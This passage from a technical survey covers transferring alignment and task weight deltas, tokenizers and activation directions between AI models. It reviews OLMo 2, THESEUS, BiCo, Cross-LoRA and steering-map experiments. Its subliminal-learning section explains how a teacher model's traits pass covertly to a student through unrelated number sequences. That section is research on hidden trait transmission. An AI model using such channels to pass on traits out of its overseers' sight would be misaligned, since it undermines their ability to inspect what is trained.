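All five models come from one pretraining run and share a tokenizer, yet transferring a delta between them can work better than direct tuning or severely reduce accuracy. The delta from the 300K checkpoint cut the final checkpoint's accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%. A shared starting point is not enough for a delta to transfer well if one model's weights have since changed a lot.

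Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models lie in a linearly connected region of weight space, meaning models on the straight line between them also perform well. They infer this from which transfers succeeded. They also conclude that stronger recipients make better use of a delta. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the two strongest checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart, while the weaker ones are about 300,000 steps apart.

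The distance between checkpoints doesn't fully explain how well a delta transfers. The last stage 1 checkpoint and the first stage 2 checkpoint are also about 6,000 steps apart, but the earlier delta improved the later model by 4.1 points, while the later delta made the earlier model slightly worse. Over those 6,000 steps, the untuned model's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 64.5%. A plausible explanation is that the later delta relies on mathematical abilities the earlier model hadn't yet learnt, which would fit the selection view.

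Instruction-following transferred across this gap much better than arithmetic did. When Lin and colleagues added the complete alignment delta of the finished OLMo 2 to the last stage 1 checkpoint, its IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, not far below OLMo 2 Instruct's 75.6%. Its GSM8K score reached 40.2%, compared with 85.3% for OLMo 2 Instruct. An alignment delta can therefore improve a less developed base model's instruction-following even when most of the improvement in arithmetic is lost.

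Further tuning on the mathematics data also reversed the damage from a mismatched delta. The final checkpoint, which had fallen to 19.6%, reached 78.6%, 3.1 points higher than direct tuning without the delta.

### Changing the tokenizer and keeping the origin

Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, made the opposite change, replacing a model's tokenizer and leaving its inner layers alone. This is difficult because a new vocabulary contains tokens for which the model has no embeddings (the rows of weights that represent each token in the input and output layers).

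They trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to supply the missing rows. Suppose the new vocabulary has a single token for "illegal", which the old tokenizer splits into "ill" and "egal". The hypernetwork takes the old embeddings of those two pieces, passes them through a few layers and produces one input embedding and one output embedding for "illegal". It does the same for every other token in the new vocabulary.

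To train it, the software builds a new random tokenizer at each step from pieces of text in the training data. The hypernetwork predicts embeddings for that tokenizer, and the frozen language model uses them to predict the next token. The training then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}\left(T_{\text{new}}(x),\,H(V_{\text{new}}),\,\psi\right)$$

where $T_{\text{new}}(x)$ is the text $x$ as the new tokenizer cuts it, $H(V_{\text{new}})$ is the set of predicted embeddings for the new vocabulary and $\psi$ is the model's inner weights. An extra penalty keeps tokens that appear in both vocabularies close to their old embeddings. After seeing many tokenizers, the hypernetwork can handle one that it never trained on.

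Minixhofer and colleagues used a hypernetwork to give the Mistral 7B base model GPT-2's tokenizer. The model's average on five English tests fell from 76.9% to 73.0%, compared with 55.6% for the best earlier training-free method. They then used the same hypernetwork, trained only on the base model, to replace the tokenizer of Mistral 7B Instruct. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks judged by GPT-3.5.

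| Version of Mistral 7B Instruct | Score |
|---|---|
| **Original** | 7.33 |
| **Original tokenizer, embeddings from the base model** | 7.48 |
| **GPT-2 tokenizer, best earlier method** | 5.03 |
| **GPT-2 tokenizer, hypernetwork** | 6.56 |
| **GPT-2 tokenizer, hypernetwork and further training** | 6.82 |

This is also a test of the alignment delta, although Minixhofer and colleagues don't present it as one. The base and Instruct models receive the same new embeddings, so they differ only by the part of the delta in the inner layers. Adding that part to the base model with the new tokenizer would therefore give exactly the Instruct model with the new tokenizer, which kept most of its chat ability.

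The second row shows why leaving out the embeddings, as Huang and colleagues did for Breeze, can do little harm. Putting the base model's embeddings back into the Instruct model didn't lower its score, so Mistral's tuning seems to have stored almost nothing essential in the embeddings. The two sets of embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 98.6%.

The 0.77 points lost with the hypernetwork are not all due to the delta, since the base model also got worse with the new tokenizer. For the last row, Minixhofer and colleagues trained the base model on about 800 million more tokens with the new tokenizer, then scaled the resulting tokenizer-adaptation delta and added it to the Instruct model. The best scaling factor they tried recovered about a third of the loss.

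*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* presents a later method that replaces tokenizers without extra training, whereas the refitted copy of Llama 3.2 3B mentioned earlier needed some.

### Why a shared origin lets traits pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning experiments test whether a shared starting point matters without adding a weight delta to a model. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, and gave the teacher a system prompt about loving owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that after training on numbers from this teacher, the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the effect in Cloud and colleagues' experiments required the two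 models to share a base or behave very similarly.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about gradients. Suppose tuning has moved the teacher from the shared weights by a small delta $\tau$, and the student still has the original weights. On some unrelated text, let $J$ be the table of every output's sensitivity to every weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\tau$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

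$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\tau,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau^{\top}\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\tau\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the student moves in the direction of the teacher's delta. It can't be negative, whatever the text is about. If the teacher's delta was a small step that strengthened a preference for owls, a student that moves in roughly the same direction will also acquire some of that preference.

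The earlier two-weight example shows how this depends on the starting point. The donor's sensitivities were 3 and 1 and its delta was 2 and 1, which raised the output by 7. A student with the same sensitivities and a step size of 0.1 changes its weights by 2.1 and 0.7, close to the direction of the delta. A student with sensitivities of −1 and 1 and the same gap of 7 changes its weights by −0.7 and 0.7. Both students get closer to the teacher's output on this text, but the second moves slightly away from the teacher's delta.

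The argument applies only to the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as a local statement that doesn't guarantee continued alignment once the teacher has moved far from the shared weights. A larger delta gives the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the delta. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines longer training on a toy task, handwritten digit recognition, over 100 runs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the same task. The teacher has extra outputs that aren't used to classify digits, and the student learns to classify digits by copying only those outputs on random noise, provided it started from the same weights.

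The owl-loving teacher got its preference from a prompt, so it has no weight delta for the student to follow. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* finds that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's hidden states, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the effect. The vector also changes which numbers the teacher chooses in ways specific to that model, which would explain why a different model learns so little from them. Steering OLMo 3 with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen2.5 had written with the same traits.

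### What the replications found

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5 7B and more weakly with Gemma 3 4B. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of responses after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with 0.06% in the control. But Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, even though its teacher and student were the same model. A shared base therefore doesn't guarantee transfer.

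Transfer is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) used only teachers and students with the same base model. In 75% of its evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favored emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. The effect can still last through repeated transfers. Vo and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, each time training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B on numbers generated by the previous copy. The owl appeared in 55.6% of responses after the first round and 21.1% after the tenth.

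Training settings strongly affect transfer. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on 25,800 number sequences from a copy of the model with a preference for cats. The model named the cat in 3% of responses when all its weights were trained, and in 87% when only the smallest LoRA add-on was trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also worked. The training settings may therefore have caused some earlier failures to transfer traits between different models.

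Their own test across families supports a weaker version of the original claim. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and another copy of Qwen2.5 7B on one million number sequences from a Qwen2.5 7B that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of responses, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 responses before training. So a trait can pass between families through numbers, but very weakly.

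*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that skill at counting letters did not transfer to a student with a different base model from its teacher. A student with the same Qwen base as the teacher improved greatly after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, reaching 59.8% in the best setup. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron series scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training brought it to 80.9%.

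Preferences transfer between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues found such transfer with filtered answers to everyday instructions, and Aden-Ali and colleagues found it with existing preference data that they selected to favour a trait. According to Vo and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that Cloud and colleagues' attempts at transfer across models mostly failed because they used numbers.

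At least some of this transfer happens because the text still contains hints. Feng and colleagues examined Draganov and colleagues' data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, and found that about one response in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they produced new data and filtered it with a stricter judge, students named Catholicism about half as often. Picking up such hints is ordinary learning from text, which a student from any family can do. Hints may not explain every result with ordinary language. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, then trained another copy of the model on the paraphrases. That copy's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points. They didn't try this with a student from another family.

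Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred across families much more reliably when they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every token instead of on sampled text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. The pairs had compatible tokenizers, and where the families differed, the training used only the tokens on which both tokenizers agreed. Much of the transfer came directly from the probabilities of animal names. When they removed those names from a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

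### Whether origin or tokenizer is the larger obstacle

For weight deltas, distance between the models' weights is a larger obstacle than a change of tokenizer. Mistral 7B Instruct lost about a tenth of its MT-Bench score with a new tokenizer, while OLMo 2 lost more than two-thirds of its GSM8K accuracy with a delta from a distant checkpoint that used the same tokenizer. The tests and the kinds of tuning differ, so the sizes of these losses are only roughly comparable. But the difference makes sense, because a new tokenizer directly affects only the embeddings, which an experimenter can predict again or leave out of the delta, while a long stretch of further pretraining can change every layer.

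Subliminal learning from numbers also depends largely on a shared pretraining run. Tang and colleagues' Pythia models share a tokenizer, and changing only the pretraining run removed most of the effect. For token probabilities and logit shifts, a mismatched vocabulary is a bigger problem than a different pretraining run.

Experimenters therefore don't need to match two models' weights before adding a delta if the models share a pretrained starting point and neither has moved too far from it. Models pretrained separately need their weights matched first. To compare the effects of a different tokenizer and separate pretraining directly, an experimenter could apply one alignment delta to three versions of a recipient: one close to the donor, one with only its tokenizer changed, and one with the same tokenizer but a separate pretraining run.

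## Weight deltas between models pretrained separately

Two models can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. A weight delta copied from one to the other then changes the wrong neurons. Suppose two neurons determine a score for refusing a request. In the donor, neuron 1 responds to how dangerous the request sounds ($d$) and neuron 2 to how unclear it is ($u$). In the recipient, neuron 1 responds to $u$ and neuron 2 to $d$.

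| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Donor** | danger, weight 1 | unclear, weight 3 | $d+3u$ |
| **Recipient** | unclear, weight 3 | danger, weight 1 | $d+3u$ |
| **Donor after tuning** | danger, weight 3 | unclear, weight 3 | $3d+3u$ |
| **Recipient with the copied delta** | unclear, weight 5 | danger, weight 1 | $d+5u$ |

Tuning adds 2 to the donor's weight for danger, so the delta is (2, 0). The same delta adds 2 to the recipient's weight for unclear requests, which makes the recipient more likely to refuse those but no more likely to refuse dangerous ones. Reordering the delta to (0, 2) fixes this, but someone has to find the right order first, and ten neurons have over 3.6 million possible orders.

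Separately pretrained models differ in more than the order of their neurons. One model may use a single neuron for something that another spreads over several. If the models differ in width, their weight matrices have different sizes, so a delta from one can't be added to the other. If they differ in depth, someone also has to decide which layers correspond. Different vocabularies make the token embeddings hard to match as well.

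### Models with the same architecture

The most direct solution is to search for the best reordering. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung et al., 2026) tested an existing method of this kind, TransFusion, on two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. TransFusion raised the recipient's average accuracy on eight image-classification tasks from 62.2% to 63.7%, which closed only about 5% of the gap to the 92.9% achieved by direct tuning.

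GradFix, the gradient-sign method from Rinaldi and colleagues described earlier, uses a majority vote among a few labelled examples to choose which entries of the donor's delta to delete. It doesn't match neurons. The table shows average accuracy on five image-classification tasks.

| | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned recipient** | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| **Copied delta** | 54.8% | 54.8% |
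| **Recipient tuned on the same examples** | 59.9% | 65.0% |
| **GradFix** | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| **Recipient tuned on the full dataset** | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The donor may account for little of this gain. Rinaldi and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the size of each entry in the donor's delta and takes every sign, which determines the direction a weight moves, from the recipient's gradients. With one example per class, it reached 64.2%, almost the same as GradFix. The donor's sizes were useless with random signs (54.5%), but they gave 92.9% with signs from the recipient's own fully tuned delta. Replacing the donor's sizes with a constant would show whether the donor contributes anything that a single step of ordinary training wouldn't.

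GradFix also transferred text-classification deltas from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5. With 50 examples per class, average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 58.5%. Tuning on the same examples gave 42.3%, and full tuning gave 89.4%. But FLAN-T5 appears to descend from T5 v1.1, so this isn't a clean test of separately pretrained models.

The method in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* trains an orthogonal map for each layer. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it. Reordering neurons is one special case. If $U$ is the map for a layer, the recipient receives

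$$\Delta W_B=U^{\top}\,\Delta W_A\,U$$

where $\Delta W_A$ is the donor's delta for that layer. The map starts out changing nothing, and training adjusts it to reduce the recipient's error on labelled images from the new task, with 100 images per task.

On eight image-classification tasks, the recipient scored 51.8% untuned, 51.5% with the copied delta and 71.9% with the rotated one. Direct tuning on the same images reached 72.9%, so anyone with those images could do slightly better without a donor. Training the rotation may also teach the recipient the task, rather than just match the donor's coordinates to the recipient's. A rotation of a 768-dimensional space has about 295,000 adjustable values, which is plenty to fit 100 images. Training the rotation with a random delta instead would show how much the donor's delta matters.

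### Matching activations: THESEUS

THESEUS can transfer a delta to a model of a different width, using maps it calculates without training them on the task. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) apply it separately to each weight matrix in the model's layers.

The first step is to run the same inputs through both untuned models and record the layer's input and output activations. Each recording is a table $H$ with one row per token (or per patch, for images) and one column per dimension.

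The second step fits an orthogonal map from the donor's recorded inputs to the recipient's:

$$\min_{T_{\text{in}}}\left\lVert H_A^{\text{in}}\,T_{\text{in}}-H_B^{\text{in}}\right\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad T_{\text{in}}T_{\text{in}}^{\top}=I$$

This is a Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If $(H_A^{\text{in}})^{\top}H_B^{\text{in}}$ has the singular value decomposition $P\Sigma Q^{\top}$, then $T_{\text{in}}=PQ^{\top}$. The same calculation on the recorded outputs gives $T_{\text{out}}$. If the recipient is wider than the donor, the map places the donor's space inside the recipient's larger one.

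The third step looks for a recipient delta $\tau_B$ that has the same effect as the donor's delta $\tau_A$:

$$\min_{\tau_B}\left\lVert H_A^{\text{in}}\tau_A^{\top}(H_A^{\text{out}})^{\top}-H_B^{\text{in}}\tau_B^{\top}(H_B^{\text{out}})^{\top}\right\rVert^2$$

The product $H_A^{\text{in}}\tau_A^{\top}$ is the change that the delta makes to the layer's outputs. Multiplying it by the original outputs gives a table of inner products, whose entry (3, 7) measures how far the change at token 3 points towards the original output at token 7. The table has one row and one column per token whatever the width of the model, so the two models' tables are directly comparable. If the maps from the second step convert the donor's recordings into the recipient's, the solution is

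$$\tau_B=T_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}$$

In the two-neuron example, the donor's neuron 1 would always match the recipient's neuron 2 in the recordings, so the fitted map would swap the two and turn (2, 0) into (0, 2).

The ban on stretching matters because a few batches of inputs leave many directions almost unobserved, and an unrestricted map can greatly magnify those directions. When Rinaldi and colleagues fitted unrestricted maps to two batches of 32 images, the recipient's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 4.5%, while THESEUS raised it to 66.6%.

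The THESEUS experiments moved image-classification deltas from a CLIP model to a wider one with different pretraining data. With 50 batches, the average over eight tasks reached 69.5%, compared with 90.4% for direct tuning, which closed 34% of the gap. Padding the donor's delta with zeros to make it fit gave 58.5%, slightly below the untuned score. In the most useful control, a random delta went through the same fitted maps and gave only 59.0% with two batches, so the gain here comes from the donor's delta.

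When the recipient had twice as many layers as the donor, a new layer was inserted after each of the donor's, usually by averaging neighbouring layers. This lowered the donor's accuracy before tuning to 8.5%, but the delta raised the recipient's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%. Tuning the recipient directly gave 94.6%.

The tests on language models are harder to interpret. Rinaldi and colleagues moved text-classification deltas from T5-3B to T5-Large, then trained a small classifier on the recipient's hidden states. The delta raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9% with 20 batches of examples, but only from 81.9% to 85.8% with 100 batches, because the classifier could then learn most of the task without the delta. In a version without any new training, the recipient with the delta used the donor's tuned classifier and scored 58.8%. An untuned recipient with a random classifier scored 42.4%,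 and direct tuning scored 91.1%. A fairer baseline would give the untuned recipient the donor's classifier too, since a random classifier can only guess.

The paper also transfers a news-summarization delta from Flan-T5 to T5 v1.1. The summaries' overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.105 to 0.144 at best, which the paper reports as a 36.5% relative improvement. Direct tuning reached 0.282, so the transfer closed 22% of the gap. These two models probably share an origin as well.

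### Matching gradients as well

Son and colleagues argue that activations are the wrong thing to match on the output side. Under plain gradient descent, the delta of a layer is a sum over training steps:

$$\tau=-\sum_t \eta_t\,g_t^{\top}x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and $\eta_t$ is the step size. If the third input is large and the loss would fall if the fifth output rose, the step strengthens the weight that connects them. One side of the delta is therefore in the coordinates of the inputs and the other in the coordinates of the output gradients.

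Son and colleagues' method, BiCo, fits the input map to activations, as THESEUS does, but fits the output map to gradients. It applies the two maps to the delta the same way THESEUS does. Computing the gradients requires labelled examples and a backward pass through both untuned models. The derivation holds only approximately for the experiments, because Son and colleagues tuned the donors with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight.

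Both papers transferred image-classification deltas between CLIP models with the same architecture and the same two pretraining datasets. The table compares their average accuracies over eight tasks, with five examples per class for the methods that need them.

| | THESEUS paper | BiCo paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned recipient** | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| **Copied delta** | 60.6% | 54.2% |
| **GradFix** | 73.3% | 70.8% |
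| **THESEUS** | 73.7% | 68.9% |
| **BiCo** | – | 80.0% |
| **Recipient tuned directly** | 92.3% | 92.9% |

BiCo closed 58% of the gap. THESEUS closed 42% in its own paper and 22% in Son and colleagues' rerun. The two papers may have set the strength of the delta differently, which would also explain why the copied delta was harmless in one and damaging in the other. Park and Cho gained less than one point from THESEUS on larger models of matching architecture, although they added each delta at only a quarter of its strength.

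When the recipient was wider than the donor, BiCo used 100 labelled images per task to raise average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5%, closing 54% of the gap to direct tuning. It also worked when the recipient had twice as many layers as the donor. Son and colleagues paired each recipient layer with the donor layer at about the same relative depth, and average accuracy rose to 83.2%, compared with 94.7% for direct tuning. The paper reports an untuned average of 70.3%, but the eight scores behind it average 73.0%, so the gain was about 10 points rather than 13.

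BiCo's text-classification gains were smaller. With 200 examples to fit the maps and train a classifier, its delta raised T5-Large from 71.1% to 76.1%, while full tuning reached 86.8%.

Labelled examples could also train the recipient directly, so Son and colleagues compared BiCo with one step of direct tuning on the same examples. With five examples per class and a wider recipient, accuracy was 78.5% for BiCo, 67.2% for the single step and 61.7% for THESEUS. This comparison gives the methods similar amounts of computation, but someone with a few labelled examples could take many more steps. A stronger baseline would tune the recipient on those examples until its accuracy stopped improving.

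The gradients may also provide the recipient with information about the task, not just about its own coordinates. When Son and colleagues matched only the output gradients of two models with the same architecture, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 70.5%. This gain is surprisingly large because the inputs were unmatched, which left that side of the delta in the wrong coordinates. Putting a random delta through BiCo's maps would help explain the gain.

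Neither method is ready for transfer from Llama to Qwen. The recordings have to match row by row, and different tokenizers break that match. Son and colleagues leave different tokenizers and substantially different architectures to future work.

### Across language-model families

In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer deltas using only the models' weights, without matching recordings. The deltas were LoRA add-ons trained on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and the donors and recipients were instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

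Cross-LoRA applies singular value decomposition to each pair of corresponding weight matrices and keeps the 320 strongest directions in each. It then looks for a matrix $P$ that turns the donor's directions $U_A$ into the recipient's directions $U_B$:

$$\min_P\left\lVert PU_A-U_B\right\rVert^2$$

Because the columns of $U_A$ are orthonormal, the map $P=U_BU_A^{\top}$ in this step always gives a perfect fit, even if the two models have nothing in common. It pairs the donor's strongest direction with the recipient's strongest, the second with the second and so on, without any evidence that the paired directions serve the same function. The formula that then projects the delta is defined only for matrices of equal size, so it's unclear exactly how the method handles models of different widths.

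The results show little sign of transfer. For 13 of the 16 combinations of recipient and test in the main table, the score changed by less than 0.5% of its original value. The largest gain was on a test of difficult science questions, where Gemma 2 2B rose from 71.4% to 75.2%. The relative gains in the table average 0.67% from transfer and 1.32% from direct training, although Xia and colleagues report nearly equal averages of 0.85% and 0.98%.

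Direct training was also a weak comparison, since it sometimes made the recipient worse. It helped most with Llama 3.2 3B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, where it raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%. The transferred add-on reached 56.7%, closing about 2% of that gap. The add-on did much better on the difficult science questions, raising Llama's accuracy from 68.4% to 70.7%, compared with 70.8% for direct training. On an easier set of science questions, however, resizing the donor's matrices to fit gave 83.2%, compared with Cross-LoRA's 83.3%.

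*TITOK* (Jung and Kim, 2025) uses the donor's delta to choose training data for the recipient. It starts with a donor that has a LoRA adapter for some task. The donor writes new questions and answers, and *TITOK* scores each answer token by how much the adapter raised its log-probability. Emulated fine-tuning adds this same log-ratio to a recipient's scores, but *TITOK* uses it only to select the answers with the highest average scores and then the highest-scoring tokens within them. The recipient trains a new LoRA adapter to predict those tokens. If the tokenizers differ, *TITOK* lines up matching stretches of text and copies or averages the selection marks onto the recipient's tokens.

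Jung and Kim tested TiTok on reasoning, exam questions and personalization (adapting answers to an individual user). On average, it outperformed the recipient without an add-on by 9.9%, ordinary distillation by 8.5% and TransLoRA, an earlier method that also uses synthetic data, by 4.4%. Those averages cover four pairs of models. Only the transfer from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B is between families, and one of the others is from Mistral 7B to itself. None of the three baselines is a recipient trained on the original task data, so the averages don't show how close TiTok came to matching that training.

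### Transferring the effect without the weights

Park and Cho avoid the problem of matching coordinates by transferring only the measured effect of tuning. Their descriptor is the table of image–text similarity shifts described earlier. They solve for a matrix $A$ that produces the same shifts in the recipient, and build it into the last layer:

$$W\leftarrow(I+\alpha A)\,W$$

Here $W$ is the last layer's weights and $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 0.5. The calculation needs unlabelled images and class names from the task, but no donor weights.

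They gave each recipient two image-classification tasks at once, taken from two other models. Over 3,360 combinations of donors, recipients and tasks, average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 79.1% on the first task and from 61.0% to 72.6% on the second. The same procedure reached 83.6% and 76.7% when the recipient used descriptors from its own tuning, so transfer from other models kept 80% and 74% of the gain. A random descriptor of the same size reduced accuracy to about 32%.

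These percentages are relative to the recipient's own descriptors rather than to ordinary tuning, so they differ from gap closed as defined earlier. This makes them a good measure of the loss from changing models, separate from the loss from the method itself. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same images, with labels, produced larger improvements on the two tasks. The transferred edit also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, which was not one of the tasks, from 72.3% to 69.1%.

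Much of the gain survives even though the part of the shift specific to each model is about as large as the part that models share. Park and Cho measured a cosine similarity of 0.47 between shifts, close to the 0.5 expected if two shifts consist of the same shared part plus unrelated remainders, each as large as the shared part. A remainder that large can still do little harm in classification, where an answer is correct as long as the right label scores highest. It may do more harm in a long response, because a wrong token early on affects everything after it. The gains were also uneven, with at most two points on two of the eight tasks and about two points on the audio tasks that Park and Cho tried.

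### What counts as transferring a weight delta

These methods use very different amounts of the donor's delta. The table lists what each one needs to fit the recipient, what it takes from the donor, and what kind of tuning the researchers transferred.

| Method | Needed to fit the recipient | Taken from the donor | Tuning moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GradFix** | Labelled examples, gradients | Delta entries that agree with the recipient's gradients | Image and text classification |
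| **Few-shot orthogonal alignment** | Labelled examples, training of the maps | Whole delta, rotated | Image classification |
| **THESEUS** | Unlabelled inputs | Whole delta, rotated | Image and text classification, summarization |
| **BiCo** | Labelled examples, gradients | Whole delta, rotated | Image and text classification |
| **Cross-LoRA** | Weights only | LoRA delta, projected | Multiple-choice questions |
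| **TiTok** | Training on synthetic text | Text and token scores | Reasoning, exam questions, personalization |
| **Platonic task arithmetic** | Unlabelled images, class names | Changes in similarity scores | Image and audio classification |

THESEUS and BiCo transfer a weight delta in the ordinary sense, since they rewrite the donor's delta in the recipient's coordinates. Few-shot orthogonal alignment formally does the same, but it trains the maps on the task, so any gain is hard to attribute to the donor. GradFix is closer to a training step that takes its update sizes from the donor. TiTok transfers training data, and Park and Cho transfer an effect on outputs. Both may be useful in practice, but neither shows that one model's weight changes would work in another model. Replacing the donor's delta with a random one is a good test for the borderline cases, because if the recipient improves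 just as much, the gain came from the fitting.

None of these seven studies transferred preference tuning or general instruction following. In Cross-LoRA and TiTok, the recipients had already learnt to follow instructions. TiTok's personalization tasks come closest to preference tuning, but they don't involve learning from comparisons between responses. GradFix and BiCo both need gradients on labelled examples. For preference tuning, those examples would be pairs of better and worse responses, and anyone who has such pairs can run DPO on the recipient directly. THESEUS is a better candidate because it can fit its maps to ordinary text. It normally uses labelled data to choose the strength of the delta, but in one test with image classifiers it did nearly as well at full strength (71.2%) as at the best strength (73.3%).

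For image classification, the evidence supports the translation view. Copying deltas unchanged between separately pretrained models doesn't help, as the shared-origin view predicts, but rotating them first can close between a fifth and two-thirds of the gap to direct tuning. Transfer is much harder between language models from different families, where the one method that moved weight deltas directly had almost no effect on most tests. Activation directions are easier to try across families because a single vector needs only one map at one layer, while a weight delta needs two maps for every matrix.

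## Mapping activation directions from one model to another

Moving an activation direction between models requires a map from one model's hidden states to the other's. Experimenters usually run the same texts through both models and fit the map to the resulting hidden states. They can then use the mapped direction to detect something in the recipient's hidden states, such as a harmful request, or to steer the recipient's behaviour. Success at either doesn't show that alignment tuning has transferred, especially if the recipient's developer had already tuned it to behave that way.

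### The procedure

Bello and colleagues used these steps to carry directions from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record the hidden states. For base models, they used ten million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. For instruction-tuned models, they used a mixture that was one-third chat.
2. Choose one layer in each model, at about the same relative depth.
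3. Fit a matrix $A$ and a constant $p$ that bring the donor's hidden states $h_S$ as close as possible to the recipient's hidden states $h_T$:

$$\min_{A,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left\lVert A\,h_S(x)+p-h_T(x)\right\rVert$$

4. Compute the direction in the donor from contrasting examples and apply the map to it.
5. Scale the result to length 1 and add it to the recipient's hidden states at every token, trying a range of strengths.

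The last step, choosing the strength, needs a new search for each recipient because hidden states can differ a lot in size between models. A strength that works in the donor may have no effect in the recipient or turn its output into nonsense.

In theory, step 4 needs only $A$, because the constant $p$ cancels. Bello and colleagues instead mapped each direction $v$ to $Av+p$, which adds the same offset to every direction regardless of the behaviour.

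Pairing layers by relative depth matches layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B with layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) also tried choosing the pairs with the lowest mapping error. This nearly always selected the earliest recipient layers available, and the results were poor. A low error can mean only that a layer is easy to predict.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested whether layers match one to one between models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each recipient layer from a weighted mixture of all the donor's layers, and a small network calculates the weights for each prompt. They trained it on 42 ordered pairs of instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For held-out prompts, they checked whether the recipient state closest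 to the mapped donor state came from the same prompt. Between models of similar size, it did 83% of the time with MATCHA and 73% when layers were matched by fixed relative depth. From smaller to larger models, the figures were 81% and 69%.

The largest improvements were between model families. The learnt weights still roughly followed relative depth, but each recipient layer drew on a band of neighbouring donor layers. Limiting each recipient layer to one donor layer worsened every retrieval score. A method that pairs single layers may therefore understate how much two models have in common.

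### Matching positions across tokenizers

Fitting a map requires pairs of corresponding hidden states. In the earlier example, the donor has one hidden state for "illegal", while the recipient has one for "ill" and another for "egal". Pairing tokens by position would match "illegal" with "ill", before the recipient has processed the rest of the word, and every later pair would be off by one.

One solution is to keep only the positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same character, which here would pair "illegal" with "egal". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) needed 100 million matched pairs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and used a more elaborate alignment method called semantic window expansion.

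Many studies avoid matching tokens between the two models by recording activations only at the last token of each prompt. This is the only prompt position at which both models have processed the whole prompt, however their tokenizers split it. But each prompt then supplies only one pair of activations. Wang et al. and Sudakov et al. both used the 1,030 training prompts from *LIMA*. A map fitted this way may also be less accurate in the middle of a response, where experimenters often want to steer.

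### Affine, ridge and orthogonal maps

An unrestricted affine map can fit all 1,030 prompts exactly even if the relationship it finds doesn't hold for new ones. Predicting one number in the recipient's hidden state from a 4,096-number donor state requires setting 4,096 coefficients, but the prompts provide only 1,030 equations. Wang and colleagues deal with this by using the pseudoinverse, which picks the exact solution with the smallest coefficients.

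Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients. With one prompt per row in the tables $H_S$ and $H_T$, it solves

$$\min_W\ \lVert H_SW-H_T\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

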